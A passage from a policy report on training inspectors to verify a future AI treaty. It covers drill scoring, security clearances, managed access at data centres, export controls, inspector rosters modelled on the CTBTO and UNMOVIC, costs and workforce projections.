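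Evaluators should therefore keep two scores. The first is the share of violations the team recognised among those whose evidence it had in front of it. This score measures the inspectors' performance, so the test of 22 should use it. The second is the share recognised among all planted violations, including those that fell outside the sample or within the tolerance. Governments should ask for the second score because it measures what the whole system would catch. If the first score is high and the second is low, the treaty needs larger samples or better instruments, and more training won't help.

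For each violation, the evaluators also record whether the team never looked, looked without noticing, noticed without reporting, or reported it with evidence that headquarters could defend. A team that reported six violations needs more training on the hardware if it noticed only those six, but if it noticed ten, its problem is with writing or with courage.

Drills without a violation matter as much as drills with one. If inspectors raise no false alarm in 22 violation-free drills, that supports a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent. At that rate, 200 inspections a year of compliant sites could produce 20 false accusations. To support a rate of 2 per cent, the inspectorate would need 114 violation-free drills without a false alarm, more than any single class could complete. It would have to combine results over several years and, in the meantime, have a second team review every accusation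 before issuing it.

The CTBTO's evaluations use desk reviews, observation, interviews and questionnaires to find out which procedures failed and why. They revealed that equipment checks at the base were weak, which a count of hits and misses would not have shown. An AI inspectorate needs large exercises for the same reason. Only a large exercise will show whether eight people can agree on a report after five days of arguing with a lawyer. However, the inspectorate should not quote the outcome as a detection rate.

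### Predictable scenarios

The CTBTO used one scenario for all its build-up exercises before the one in Jordan. This saved work and let the later exercises continue the story of the earlier ones. But people who take part twice remember what happened, so their second score would partly measure memory. For drills whose scores count, the control team should draw the violations at random from a large stock and retire each one after a few uses.

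Exercises can also become predictable in a subtler way, when organisers want to show every technique. Summers and Bramnik list one challenge as the need for sites that lead inspectors to use a wide range of techniques. There is also an audience, as about 80 ambassadors, officials and experts were due in Erongo towards the end of October to watch the teams demonstrate their methods. An inspector who knows that the organisers shipped a ground-penetrating radar to Africa can guess that something is buried there. MacLeod saw this danger in 2012, when he wanted the team in Hungary to choose its equipment based on the evidence, not to show that the equipment worked.

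Injects, the information a control team gives participants during an exercise, are part of the same problem. If the team cannot find the site, a helpful satellite image from the control team can keep the exercise going and let everyone learn more. The evaluators should still record a miss, because the team did not find the site unaided. An AI inspectorate could hold its demonstrations on different days from its scored exercises and use different violations.

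### Inspectors who know that something is hidden

A team sent to the desert to look for evidence of an explosion expects to find some, and in the Jordan exercise there was some to find. The CTBTO describes on-site inspection as a way both to catch secret tests and to refute unfounded accusations, but a scenario with a guilty host covers only the first purpose. A fair programme would include a large exercise in which the suspicious signal came from an earthquake and the inspectors had to report this to the government that sent them.

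The problem is worse for routine inspections of data centres, because most sites would be complying with the agreement. Trainees who expect a violation look harder and longer than they would on their fortieth visit of the year, so their scores overstate how well they would do on real inspections. They are also too quick to accuse a site of cheating. Deciding by coin toss whether an exercise contains a violation helps, because a pair of trainees can no longer assume that there is something to find, but violations would still be far more common than in real life. The inspectorate could make the test more realistic by planting a violation, with the owner's consent, in a few of its inspectors' ordinary visits to volunteer sites and telling the inspectors only afterwards. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags.

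### Hosts who cooperate too readily

Jordan competed to host the 2014 exercise, its king was the exercise's patron, and Jordanian representatives helped write the scenario. The exercise needed Jordan's cooperation, because nobody can search 1,000 square kilometres of a country without its help. But a state that had secretly tested a weapon would have behaved differently, and would have had six days to prepare.

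The inspectors' colleagues often play the host. They want the exercise to go well, and by the third day they begin to help the inspectors by pointing out doors. Asking them to be difficult does not solve this, because amateurs overdo it and real obstruction is mostly polite. A real host might say that the manager is in a meeting until two, or that the person with the key has gone home.

Exercises work better when the host has something to lose. The control team could place ten harmless secrets on the site, such as a customer's name on a whiteboard or the layout of a cooling system, and take a point from the host for each one that appears in the inspectors' notes. The host would also lose points for refusing access that the mock treaty grants. The first penalty would give the host a reason to delay, cover things up and argue about the treaty's wording, while the second would limit how far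 it went. The inspectors would gain nothing by collecting secrets they do not need.

Trainees should take turns as inspectors and hosts. A trainee who has spent two days guarding a server room from eight inspectors, while a supervisor counts every secret the inspectors learn, will ask for access differently when inspecting. For an AI agreement, the most useful host team would come from a country that distrusts the inspectors' country. American and Chinese engineers could take turns in each role at the same mock site, using retired chips and public models, before either government had to open a real site.

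## Clearances, state consent and the protection of secrets

The owner of a data centre could turn away an inspector even if she had passed every drill at a mock facility. To enter, she would need several permissions from different authorities, and people tend to call all of them "clearance". Confusing these permissions leads to bad plans. For example, when a government clears its engineers for secret work, they still have no permission to enter another country's data centres.

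### Four kinds of permission

| Permission | Who gives it | Evidence | Time | Refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security clearance | The inspector's own government | Checks on her finances, foreign contacts and criminal record | 243 days on average for Top Secret in the United States | The government can refuse or withdraw it |
| The inspectorate's own vetting | The head of the inspectorate | Her qualifications and conduct, and a signed secrecy agreement | At the OPCW, at least 30 days' notice to the state whose secrets she will see | Disciplinary measures after a breach |
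| Designation | The state she will inspect | Her name, nationality, rank and qualifications | Usually 30 days | The state can object at any time without giving a reason |
| Entry to one site | The host state, under the treaty and its own laws | A notice of inspection that names her | From no notice to 108 hours after the team arrives | The host can limit what she sees but must help to answer her question in another way |

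National clearance is the slowest. In the United States, an industry application for Top Secret clearance takes 20 days to open, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a trade website. The lower Secret level takes 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a lower figure of 60 days for the most sensitive posts, but this covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. In Australia, AGSVA (2026), the government's vetting agency, reported a median of 184 days for Positive Vetting, the highest level it lists, against a target of 180 business days. Priority cases took 84 days.

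A trainee who applied for an American Top Secret clearance on the first day of the proposed twelve-week course would, on average, still be waiting for it five months after graduating. She might not be able to apply that early. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), Britain considers vetting its nationals at international organisations only if they have a confirmed need to see classified information, and somebody training for an inspectorate that does not exist yet has no such need.

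NATO relies on its member states to grant its staff security clearances. According to Elegis, a Belgian law firm, NATO must dismiss an employee whose home country withdraws her clearance. NATO's appeals board ruled in 2014 that the dismissal remains lawful even if the country later restores the clearance. Allies may accept this rule, but in an AI inspectorate it would allow the United States or China to remove any of its own nationals whose findings it disliked.

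Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, each job description states what confidential information the post requires, and staff see only what they need. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, although the annex sets no end date for the basic duty not to disclose secrets. If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate promptly, and in serious cases can waive the offender's immunity so that a national court can try the case. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff.

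### Designation and how states use it

States decide which inspectors may work on their territory. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can also withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

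The rules for chemical inspectors are stricter on states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an inspector is accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days. A later objection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot have anyone removed from that team. States must also issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years.

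A state can seriously weaken inspections without breaking the IAEA's rules. In September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* that this and an earlier withdrawal had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Newly trained inspectors cannot quickly replace people who have known the same plants for years.

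An AI inspectorate would therefore have to train more people than it needs. If it wants 12 inspectors for a country that refuses a quarter of the names and later withdraws its approval from a third of those it accepted, it must propose 24 people. The country would accept 18 of them, and 12 would remain after the withdrawals. An AI treaty should also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on late objections, because a state could otherwise reject the best analyst on the morning she is due to arrive.

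Designation alone does not give inspectors access to a particular building, because most data centres belong to companies, which are not parties to treaties. Britain passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 to put the Chemical Weapons Convention into national law, according to guidance for industry from DESNZ, the British energy ministry. Countries that join an AI treaty would need similar laws before their companies had to let inspectors in.

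### National or international inspectors

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, studied who carries out inspections under 31 arms control agreements and counted 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26 per cent and an existing outside body in 21 per cent.

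The figures come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which now holds 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). They show what governments agreed to, but not whether it worked. Each mechanism counts once, however often inspectors use it, so a treaty with many mechanisms counts many times. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, but all the international inspectorates together account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same data at the same two-day event, put the number of treaties at 33.

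Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and prepare an international inspectorate for later, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will be insufficient and want a new international body. The data include no AI agreements, so we can't tell from them which team is right. If the first agreement is between the United States and China alone, though, precedent strongly suggests that the two countries would inspect each other.

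If two countries inspected each other directly, each could send nationals it had already cleared. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An American school for AI inspectors could show its students secret intelligence about Chinese data centres and let them practise in American data centres closed to foreigners. The Chinese hosts would have to assume that these inspectors also reported to American intelligence. Each country would therefore need a second course to train escorts for the other side's inspectors.

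An international school could not use such material, because its students would come from countries that distrust each other. Its basic course would have to rely on public sources and equipment the inspectorate owned. Chennery and colleagues also found that international inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other examine particular items in more depth. An international course should therefore spend more time teaching inspectors to find their way around unfamiliar sites, and a bilateral course should spend more time on a few types of chip and building.

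Nationality matters most in a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both states from the team. If an AI treaty copied this rule, no American or Chinese engineer could take part when the United States requested an inspection in China. The inspectorate would need people from other countries who could handle its hardest cases, most of whom could not learn the work at a frontier AI company at home.

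### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Few people outside governments knew how to recognise such weapons, so UNSCOM borrowed government experts, often for short missions, and their governments usually kept paying them. UNSCOM also relied on governments for aerial photographs and intelligence.

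Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, and in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission to collect intelligence for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported in March that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge. American officials acknowledged some intelligence cooperation but said it served disarmament, and UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that he had allowed spying for any government.

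For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to obstruct them. The reports made its accusations much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned.

A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC. Under resolution 1284, its staff were international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them, recruited them from a wider range of countries and had to train them, since it could no longer rely on borrowed specialists. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, after a gap of almost four years.

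UNMOVIC's rules removed the most obvious conflict of interest. The commission still could not prove that nobody on its staff reported to a government, and it still needed aircraft and satellite images from member states. It also lost some people who knew Iraq's weapons programmes well.

An AI inspectorate that borrows scarce engineers for two or three years would run the same risk as UNSCOM. It should at least pay them itself, forbid them to report to their former employers, and keep a record of every question a government asks it to investigate. During training, an instructor could play a friendly official from the trainee's embassy who asks what she saw, and a trainee who answers should fail the exercise.

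### Secrets that inspectors might carry away

Some secrets at a data centre are too large to memorise. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on a memory card, so the host can protect the weights by controlling what inspectors connect and carry. Those controls cannot stop an inspector from remembering a customer's name or the blind spot of a camera.

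| Secret | Can she memorise it? | What she can learn in class | What she should see only on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | How to compare digital fingerprints, using a public model | The result of a comparison on the host's computer |
| Chip designs | The full layout, no; an important idea, yes | Retired chips and published manuals | Covered boards of chips that the company has not released |
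| Customer data | Often | Registers with invented customers | Real registers with codes in place of names |
| Security arrangements | Often | How locks, alarms and access logs work in general | The plan and rules of that building |

The table may omit the most valuable secret, a new training method, which can save a competitor months of work and can sometimes be explained in one sentence. A training-run analyst who reads a developer's code might understand the method at once, while a hardware inspector counting servers would probably never come across it. The inspectorate should therefore apply its strictest rules to the analyst, although that post will also be the hardest to fill.

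INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep plant designs it considers especially sensitive on its own premises, where IAEA inspectors can study them, instead of sending them to Vienna. A data centre could likewise keep its floor plan and the details of its alarm system in a locked room for inspectors to read there. Inspectors would then have to prepare from a less detailed plan. Instructors should have them practise this, because a team that has always had complete drawings will spend its first morning finding its way around.

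### Managed access at a data centre

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out detailed rules for managed access during challenge inspections. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit a laboratory test to checking whether certain chemicals are present, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

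Consider a hall that officially contains 512 chips of a type the company has not announced. Here is how a visit might go:

1. At the briefing, the host identifies the hall as sensitive. The inspectors explain what they need to know, which is whether it contains more than the 512 chips.
2. The host covers the circuit boards but leaves the serial numbers visible. One inspector enters, counts the servers and opens those on her random list.
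3. Outside, a colleague reads the meter on the hall's power supply. Current chips need about 1 kilowatt each, including cooling, so he expects roughly 500 kilowatts. The meter shows 900.
4. Either the hall contains nearly 400 more chips, or the new type needs about 1.8 kilowatts. The host could settle this by revealing the new chip's power consumption, but competitors would like to know it too.
5. The host proposes running one server, chosen by the inspector, on a separate meter. A device that both sides have tested shows a green light if the result, multiplied by the number of servers, matches the total within 10 per cent.

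If the light is green, the inspectors can reasonably conclude that the hall contains no large hidden group of chips. But they cannot estimate the size of a training run, because they do not know how fast the new chip is. The host would have to give them at least an upper limit for the chip's speed and let them test that limit. Trainees should learn to notice when the information they get through managed access answers a different question from the one they came with.

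The convention also allows random selection, which protects most of a site but makes the inspection less conclusive. If undeclared chips are in one of ten closed rooms and the inspectors may open any three, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the chips, and they should state this in their report.

Two features of the chemical rules would work badly for AI. A host can negotiate for up to 108 hours after the team arrives before it must grant access, and an operator could erase every log in that time. Inspectors may also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private cars, so anyone could carry out a copy of a model in a pocket. An AI treaty should oblige the operator to preserve all records and saved models from the moment it receives notice. Trainees would then need to check whether the operator had done so.

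These rules have hardly been tested against a host with something to hide. According to an undated guide by BIS, the American export control agency that also escorts chemical weapons inspectors, no challenge inspection had ever taken place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments avoid accusing a country with a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an AI inspection.

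### Export controls in the classroom

If an instructor shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign student in the United States, American law treats this as an export to the student's country, known as a deemed export. Whether the instructor needs a licence depends on the technology and on the student's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. China's export control law also covers passing controlled technology to foreigners.

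The American rules exempt published information, the results of fundamental research and the normal content of university courses. Trainees of any nationality can therefore study most of the syllabus proposed earlier, including sampling, inspection law and the training of public models. Problems are more likely when a manufacturer's engineer explains unpublished details of how a chip protects its secret key, or shows trainees the code of a device that counts the chip's operations. An inspector needs to understand these details to judge whether an operator could have tampered with the chip or the device.

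In a class of twelve students from twelve countries, an instructor might be free to teach such a lesson to ten and need a licence to teach the other two. If those two were excluded, they would later have to rely on a device without being able to check it themselves, and if the lesson were dropped, all twelve would. Moving the course to Geneva would not help much, because taking the technology there is an ordinary export.

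The simplest remedy is to use verification devices with published designs. Students of every nationality could study them, and suspicious governments could check them for hidden functions. Attackers could study them too, so the devices would have to remain secure even with their designs public. Where a manufacturer refuses to publish, governments could license the whole course in advance. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, already admits foreign nationals to its measurement courses, so governments can make such arrangements when they want to.

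### Does the training itself spread secrets?

Teaching inspectors to recognise a disguised training run also shows them how to disguise one. Trainees eventually take that knowledge home, and a government might nominate someone to acquire it. The examiner's course raises a further concern, because tests of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain dangerous information.

Training hardware inspectors carries little risk of spreading harmful knowledge. Knowing how to count servers and read labels does not help anyone build a better AI model, and a government that wants to hide chips would think of moving them without any training. Researchers have also published many ways to disguise a training run. The inspectorate could keep newly discovered methods at headquarters until it had a way to detect them, but students would then practise only against older ones.

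An essay in War on the Rocks points out that improved AI analysis helps inspectors to detect violations but also to infer secrets from the same data. For example, a power recording collected to find hidden training might reveal how busy a company's customers are. The inspectorate therefore has to control what its staff do with data they obtained lawfully.

One way to protect secrets is to split the work so that nobody sees everything, but this can hide evidence that inspectors need. In the log exercise described earlier, two entries listed the same 32 chips for the same 20 hours. If instructors divided the entries at random between two analysts, there would be a 50% chance that the two conflicting entries would go to different analysts. In that case, neither analyst would notice the conflict, and together they would report 652 unexplained chip-hours instead of the true 1,292. It would be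 better to give each analyst all the entries for certain chips. They could then see conflicts on the same chip, though each would still miss patterns across the whole site.

Automated checks can reveal less to inspectors. A program on the host's computer could compare a model with its declared fingerprint and report only whether they match, much as the British-Norwegian warhead detector showed its result only with lights. The inspector would then learn almost nothing she could sell. But if the program reports a mismatch, she cannot tell a forgery from a harmless software update, and if she has only ever seen such results, she will not know what a normal model or log looks like. Trainees should therefore first do the whole comparison by hand on a public model, then work with a device that an instructor has secretly altered. This takes more teaching time, but without it inspectors could only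 report what the device displays.

Limits on later employment protect the secrets inspectors remember. The OPCW's five-year agreements cover disclosure but do not stop former staff from working in the chemical industry. An AI inspectorate might want to ban its former inspectors from working at AI companies for two years. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year but spent those two years in a job paying $130,000 would lose $740,000. Many of the best candidates would refuse the job, and those who accepted would return to the industry with outdated skills.

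The inspectorate could pay people during the ban, but with 200 staff on three-year contracts, about 67 would leave each year, and it would have some 134 former employees on its payroll at any time. A narrower rule would cost less. Only people who had seen unreleased chips or training code would have to wait, perhaps for a year, and only before joining a direct competitor of the company they had inspected. Everyone else could return to the industry immediately but would still have to keep what they had seen secret.

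## Starting the training before a treaty exists

An inspectorate cannot hire AI inspectors until an agreement creates it, and few engineers would leave their jobs to wait for an agreement. But a first class of inspectors would probably need more than a year and a half to get from the first planning meeting to its first inspections. The CTBTO and UNMOVIC, the UN commission for Iraq, both had to prepare for inspections they could not yet carry out, so each trained outside experts and kept a roster of them to call up when needed.

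### Surrogate inspectors for a treaty that is not in force

In 2025 the CTBTO had 96 state-nominated experts in training as surrogate inspectors and another 140 on its roster, from 74 countries in all, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 140 came from three earlier training cycles. Newer candidates follow a "linear training programme" that includes an introductory block and an advanced course. A real inspection team would have at most 40 members, so the roster has about three and a half people for every place. The CTBTO needs the surplus because some would be ill or unable to leave their jobs at six days' notice.

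Most of the courses are short, which suits people with other jobs. In April 2025, 28 participants spent five days learning to support a team in the field. In November, 23 others spent a week practising a whole search cycle, from choosing where to look to writing up what they found. Some roster members helped to teach them. Fifteen people took a seven-week online course in analysing seismic data, using cloud computers that the CTBTO rented. Another 45 experts handled the equipment in small groups at a centre near Vienna.

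The CTBTO trains future inspection team leaders separately. In a four-day course in June 2025, 13 of them wrote the reports the treaty requires and negotiated with people playing the inspected state over issues such as where the team could set up its base (*Strengthening On-site Inspection Leadership*). An AI inspectorate should choose its leaders just as early, since it would have no experienced inspectors to promote.

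Rostered inspectors have little chance to use what they learn. Twelve years passed between the large exercises in Jordan and Namibia, and nobody has ever carried out a real inspection under the treaty. The CTBTO therefore lets places on the roster expire. From October to December 2025, it marked every member as "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed online tests. These tests can show whether inspectors remember the rules, but not whether they could still set up a detector in the rain or stand up to a stubborn host.

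An AI inspectorate could measure how quickly such skills fade by retesting half of its first graduates after six months and the other half after a year, using new versions of the drills they had passed. If the group retested after a year missed many more planted violations, a yearly refresher would be too late.

### UNMOVIC's roster for Iraq

An inspectorate can quickly lose its experts when they have nothing to inspect. When UNMOVIC began work in 2000, inspections in Iraq had been suspended for more than a year. About two thirds of the professional staff of its predecessor, UNSCOM, had already left, according to UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000).

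Iraq had not agreed to let inspectors back in, so the plan was for UNMOVIC to fill the core posts in New York first and leave full recruitment until later. Other specialists would have to take UNMOVIC's course before joining the roster. They would receive a UN contract only when UNMOVIC called them up, so the roster cost little in the meantime.

The first course ran from 11 July to 10 August 2000, with 44 participants of 19 nationalities. They studied UNSCOM's past work, the legal rights of inspectors and Iraq's weapons programmes, and then split into groups for biology, chemistry, missiles and trade controls. They also had safety lessons, and academics from Columbia University lectured on Iraqi history, politics and society. The lecturers charged no fee, and the United States provided sites and staff for the safety training free of charge (UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive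 Chairman* (2000)). A second course of the same length, with 58 participants, followed in November. At that point the roster held 23 people (UNMOVIC 2000).

UNMOVIC had held five basic courses by the time Iraq agreed to inspections in September 2002. Its head, Hans Blix, opened the sixth three weeks later. He told the participants that they were already professionals in biology, chemistry or missiles, and that the course would add the background, the legal framework and the techniques of inspection (Blix (2002), in *The UNMOVIC Mission*). His advice on how to behave included "Friendly – but not cozy".

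The preparation let UNMOVIC start inspections quickly. On 8 November, the Security Council adopted the resolution that set the terms for the inspections, and UNMOVIC carried out its first one 19 days later, on 27 November. By then it had 267 inspectors and support staff on its roster. The first 11 inspectors came from headquarters and roster members followed, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). By late December, 99 of the commission's experts were in Iraq (UN News, 2002).

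A seventh course in early 2003 lasted three weeks and brought the number of people trained to 380, including 49 headquarters staff. At the end of February, 84 inspectors were in Iraq, and the commission had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites (UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003)). In March, shortly before the UN withdrew them ahead of the American-led invasion, there were 71, with 12 more on a break in Cyprus, according to an update on the IAEA's website. Inspectors rotated, so more people served than were in Iraq at any one time, but UNMOVIC had still trained roughly four people for every inspector it had there at the end of February.

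UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the roster as an asset but lists three problems the roster could not solve. Specialists who had worked on the mass production of biological or chemical weapons came from very few countries. During the inspections, the field teams and the analysts in New York competed for the same experienced people. UNMOVIC also never had enough interpreters who understood both the technology and local Iraqi jargon. Inspections between the United States and China would need interpreters who know the technology and the local jargon too, so an AI course should admit a few starting with its first class.

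UNMOVIC could hire people who had already inspected Iraqi sites, and it kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The first AI inspectors and their teachers would never have done the job, so UNMOVIC's four or five weeks of training are a poor guide to how long their course must be.

### The order of work for AI

The table shows how an AI programme could proceed. The durations are estimates based on precedents that differ from AI in ways that could make the estimates too short.

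| Step | What must exist first | Duration and basis | Possible host | Possible payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | Verification proposals, a data centre that admits observers | 4 months: a guess of one month for each role | University or research institute | Foundation |
| Instructors | Task list | 6 months: twice the three months between UNMOVIC's plan and its first course | National AI institute, with former IAEA or OPCW inspectors | Governments that lend staff |
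| Pilot course | Instructors, a borrowed server room | 4 months: twelve weeks of teaching, then revision | University computing centre | Host government or foundation |
| Reference laboratory | Task list, chips | 9 months: three to install the chips, six to record about 120 overnight runs | National laboratory | Host government |
| Mock facility | Task list, a mock treaty, a willing owner | 13 months: twelve to prepare, close to the eleven that Namibia had, and one for drills | University or government data centre | Several governments |
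| Roster | People who have passed the drills | Grows with each class: UNMOVIC's reached 267 people 28 months after its first course began | Small office beside an existing inspectorate | Participating governments |
| First supervised inspections | Roster members, borrowed supervisors, volunteer sites | 3 months: four visits for each trainee | Cloud companies and universities | Participating governments |

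These steps would take 39 months if done one after another, not counting the roster, which keeps growing, but several can overlap. Once the task list is finished, one group can recruit instructors while others build the laboratory and prepare the mock facility. On this schedule, the pilot course ends in month 14, the drills take place in month 17, and the first class completes its supervised inspections in month 20.

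On this schedule, the finish date depends on the mock facility. The instructors could be two months late without delaying the inspections, but every month spent looking for a site owner delays the inspections by a month. Hosts can also drop out. In February 2025, Sri Lanka told the CTBTO that it could not hold the exercise that later went to Namibia. An AI programme should approach at least two site owners before the task list is complete.

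The task list should come before the laboratory, even though a government can buy chips faster than it can find teachers. Without the list, nobody would know which measurements inspectors need to practise.

### Costs and who could pay them

Existing programmes give a sense of the costs involved. The CTBTO as a whole costs its members roughly $130 million a year, and they agreed in late 2025 not to raise its budget for the next two years, even for inflation. The exercise in Namibia cost about $9 million.

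A first year of AI training would be much cheaper than the Namibian exercise. The following budget is illustrative and covers one class of 20:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors | Six for a year at $130,000, the top of the range for today's inspectors | $780,000 |
| Mock facility | Retired servers, rooms and staff | $500,000 |
| Working chips for the mock facility | 160 chips rented for five weeks at $2.50 an hour | $340,000 |
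| Reference laboratory | One server with eight chips | $300,000 |
| Travel and housing | $10,000 for each trainee | $200,000 |
| Stipends | IAEA trainee rates for three months | $150,000 |
| Total | | About $2.3 million |

Salaries are the least certain cost. If the programme had to pay AI engineers $500,000 a year to teach, six instructors would cost $3 million and raise the total to about $4.5 million. It therefore makes sense to borrow instructors part-time from universities and government institutes, and to hire data-centre technicians at ordinary wages for the hardware lessons.

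In its early years, the inspectorate UNSCOM had no budget of its own, and its head spent much of his time asking governments for money. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales. UNMOVIC inherited this income and could buy most of its own instruments, so its inspectors practised beforehand on the equipment they would use.

An AI treaty could create a similar income. A yearly fee of $1 on each of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would raise about $20 million. No one can collect that fee before a treaty exists, so the early money would have to come from governments and foundations. AI companies could help by lending rooms, retired servers and technicians, but they should not pay the instructors' salaries, because graduates would later inspect those companies.

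### How many inspectors two classes a year can sustain

Suppose the programme runs two classes of 20 each year and 85 per cent of trainees qualify. It then produces 34 inspectors a year. The workforce grows until as many people leave each year as join, and from then on its size is:

workforce = classes a year × trainees per class × share who qualify × average stay in years

If inspectors stay five years on average, the inspectorate would have 2 × 20 × 0.85 × 5 = 170 of them. If they stay two and a half years, it would have 85 but pay for the same number of courses.

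The formula multiplies its four terms, so raising any of them by a tenth has the same effect, but some can rise further than others. Raising the share who qualify to 100 per cent would add less than a fifth to the workforce, and doing so by passing everyone would make the programme worse. The average stay, at two and a half years, has much more room to increase.

A longer stay takes time to show its benefit, however. If inspectors leave at a steady rate, the workforce after t years is:

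long-run workforce × (1 − e^(−t ÷ average stay))

The table starts with the short stay and changes one thing at a time before combining two of the changes.

| Programme | Inspectors after three years | Inspectors in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes a year, 85 per cent qualify, average stay 2.5 years | 59 | 85 |
| 95 per cent qualify | 66 | 95 |
| A third class each year | 89 | 128 |
| Average stay of five years | 77 | 170 |
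| A third class and a stay of five years | 115 | 255 |

For the first five and a half years, adding a third class gives the inspectorate more people than doubling the average stay. After that, doubling the stay gives it more. A government that expects an agreement soon should therefore spend on instructors and classrooms, and one that expects a long wait should spend on pay, interesting work and decent contracts.

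Keeping people longer is worth more than head counts show, because it also raises the share of staff who are experienced. On the same assumption about departures, 67 per cent of the workforce would have at least two years' experience if the average stay were five years, compared with 45 per cent if it were two and a half. Because the workforce would also be larger, there would be about 114 experienced inspectors instead of 38. UNMOVIC's field teams and analysts competed for people with this experience.

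The figures are for inspectors who could work full-time, so a roster would need more names to supply the same number. UNMOVIC had 267 people on its roster and about 100 in the field. At that ratio, 170 names would supply a little over 60 inspectors at once, not accounting for any that states refused.

### National programmes, an international school or a joint course

A national programme could start first, because a government needs no one else's permission and could pay for it from an existing budget. But an inspector trained only in Washington or Beijing would learn only from people who share one side's suspicions. Two national programmes could also teach different tolerances, so one team would accept records that the other found suspicious.

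An international school would give all inspectors the same standards and bring in people from countries without frontier AI. But it would be slow to set up, since governments would have to agree on a site, a budget and a director. UNMOVIC avoided most of this delay by holding its courses in different countries. France was to host the second and Switzerland the fifth, the sixth and seventh were in Vienna, and China supported an advanced chemical course in Beijing for 15 experts in September 2002. An AI school could likewise begin with a small staff, a syllabus and a container of retired servers, and teach wherever a government offered rooms.

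A joint pilot course for the United States and China would test the relationship that matters most. Each country could send ten people to a university in a third country for five weeks. They would count servers, draw samples, fit seals and take turns as hosts, as at the mock site described earlier. The dialogue the two countries announced in September would be a natural place to propose the course.

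It is somewhat encouraging that the United States and China both help the CTBTO prepare for a treaty that neither has ratified. In 2025 China gave substantial technical support to a field test of seismic methods in Slovakia, and the organisation continued to test analysis software from the United States. Such technical work can go on for decades without committing either government, but it can also stop in a week. A diplomatic quarrel could stop the joint course, and either side might fill its ten places with intelligence officers.

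Governments should start with national programmes and make them easy to combine later. The programmes should publish their syllabuses, keep secret material out of the basic course and exchange sealed test sets, so that each country's trainees sit some of the other's exams. If American and Chinese trainees reached the same verdict on the same 40 declarations, the two countries would have much less to settle when designing a joint course. Both governments would want to know about any disagreement before signing a treaty.

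### If no agreement comes

The training may be wasted. Three decades after the nuclear test ban opened for signature, its surrogate inspectors are still practising. Inspectors on UNMOVIC's roster did go to Iraq, but for less than four months. In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the commission was ready to return, and its report said a smaller core staff could keep it ready (United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003)). Most experts on the roster said they remained available, according to UN News' *Iraq*. UN News reported that the commission later cut its core professional staff to 51. The Council closed it in 2007 without sending it back.

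The best argument for starting early is that much of an AI course would be useful even if no treaty is signed. About eight weeks of the twelve-week syllabus proposed earlier cover skills that employers already pay for. Companies and export-control officers need to check chips against an inventory, cloud providers and security teams need to spot false entries in a register of computing jobs, and auditors need to understand what records a training run leaves behind. Interviewing and clear reporting are useful to all of them.

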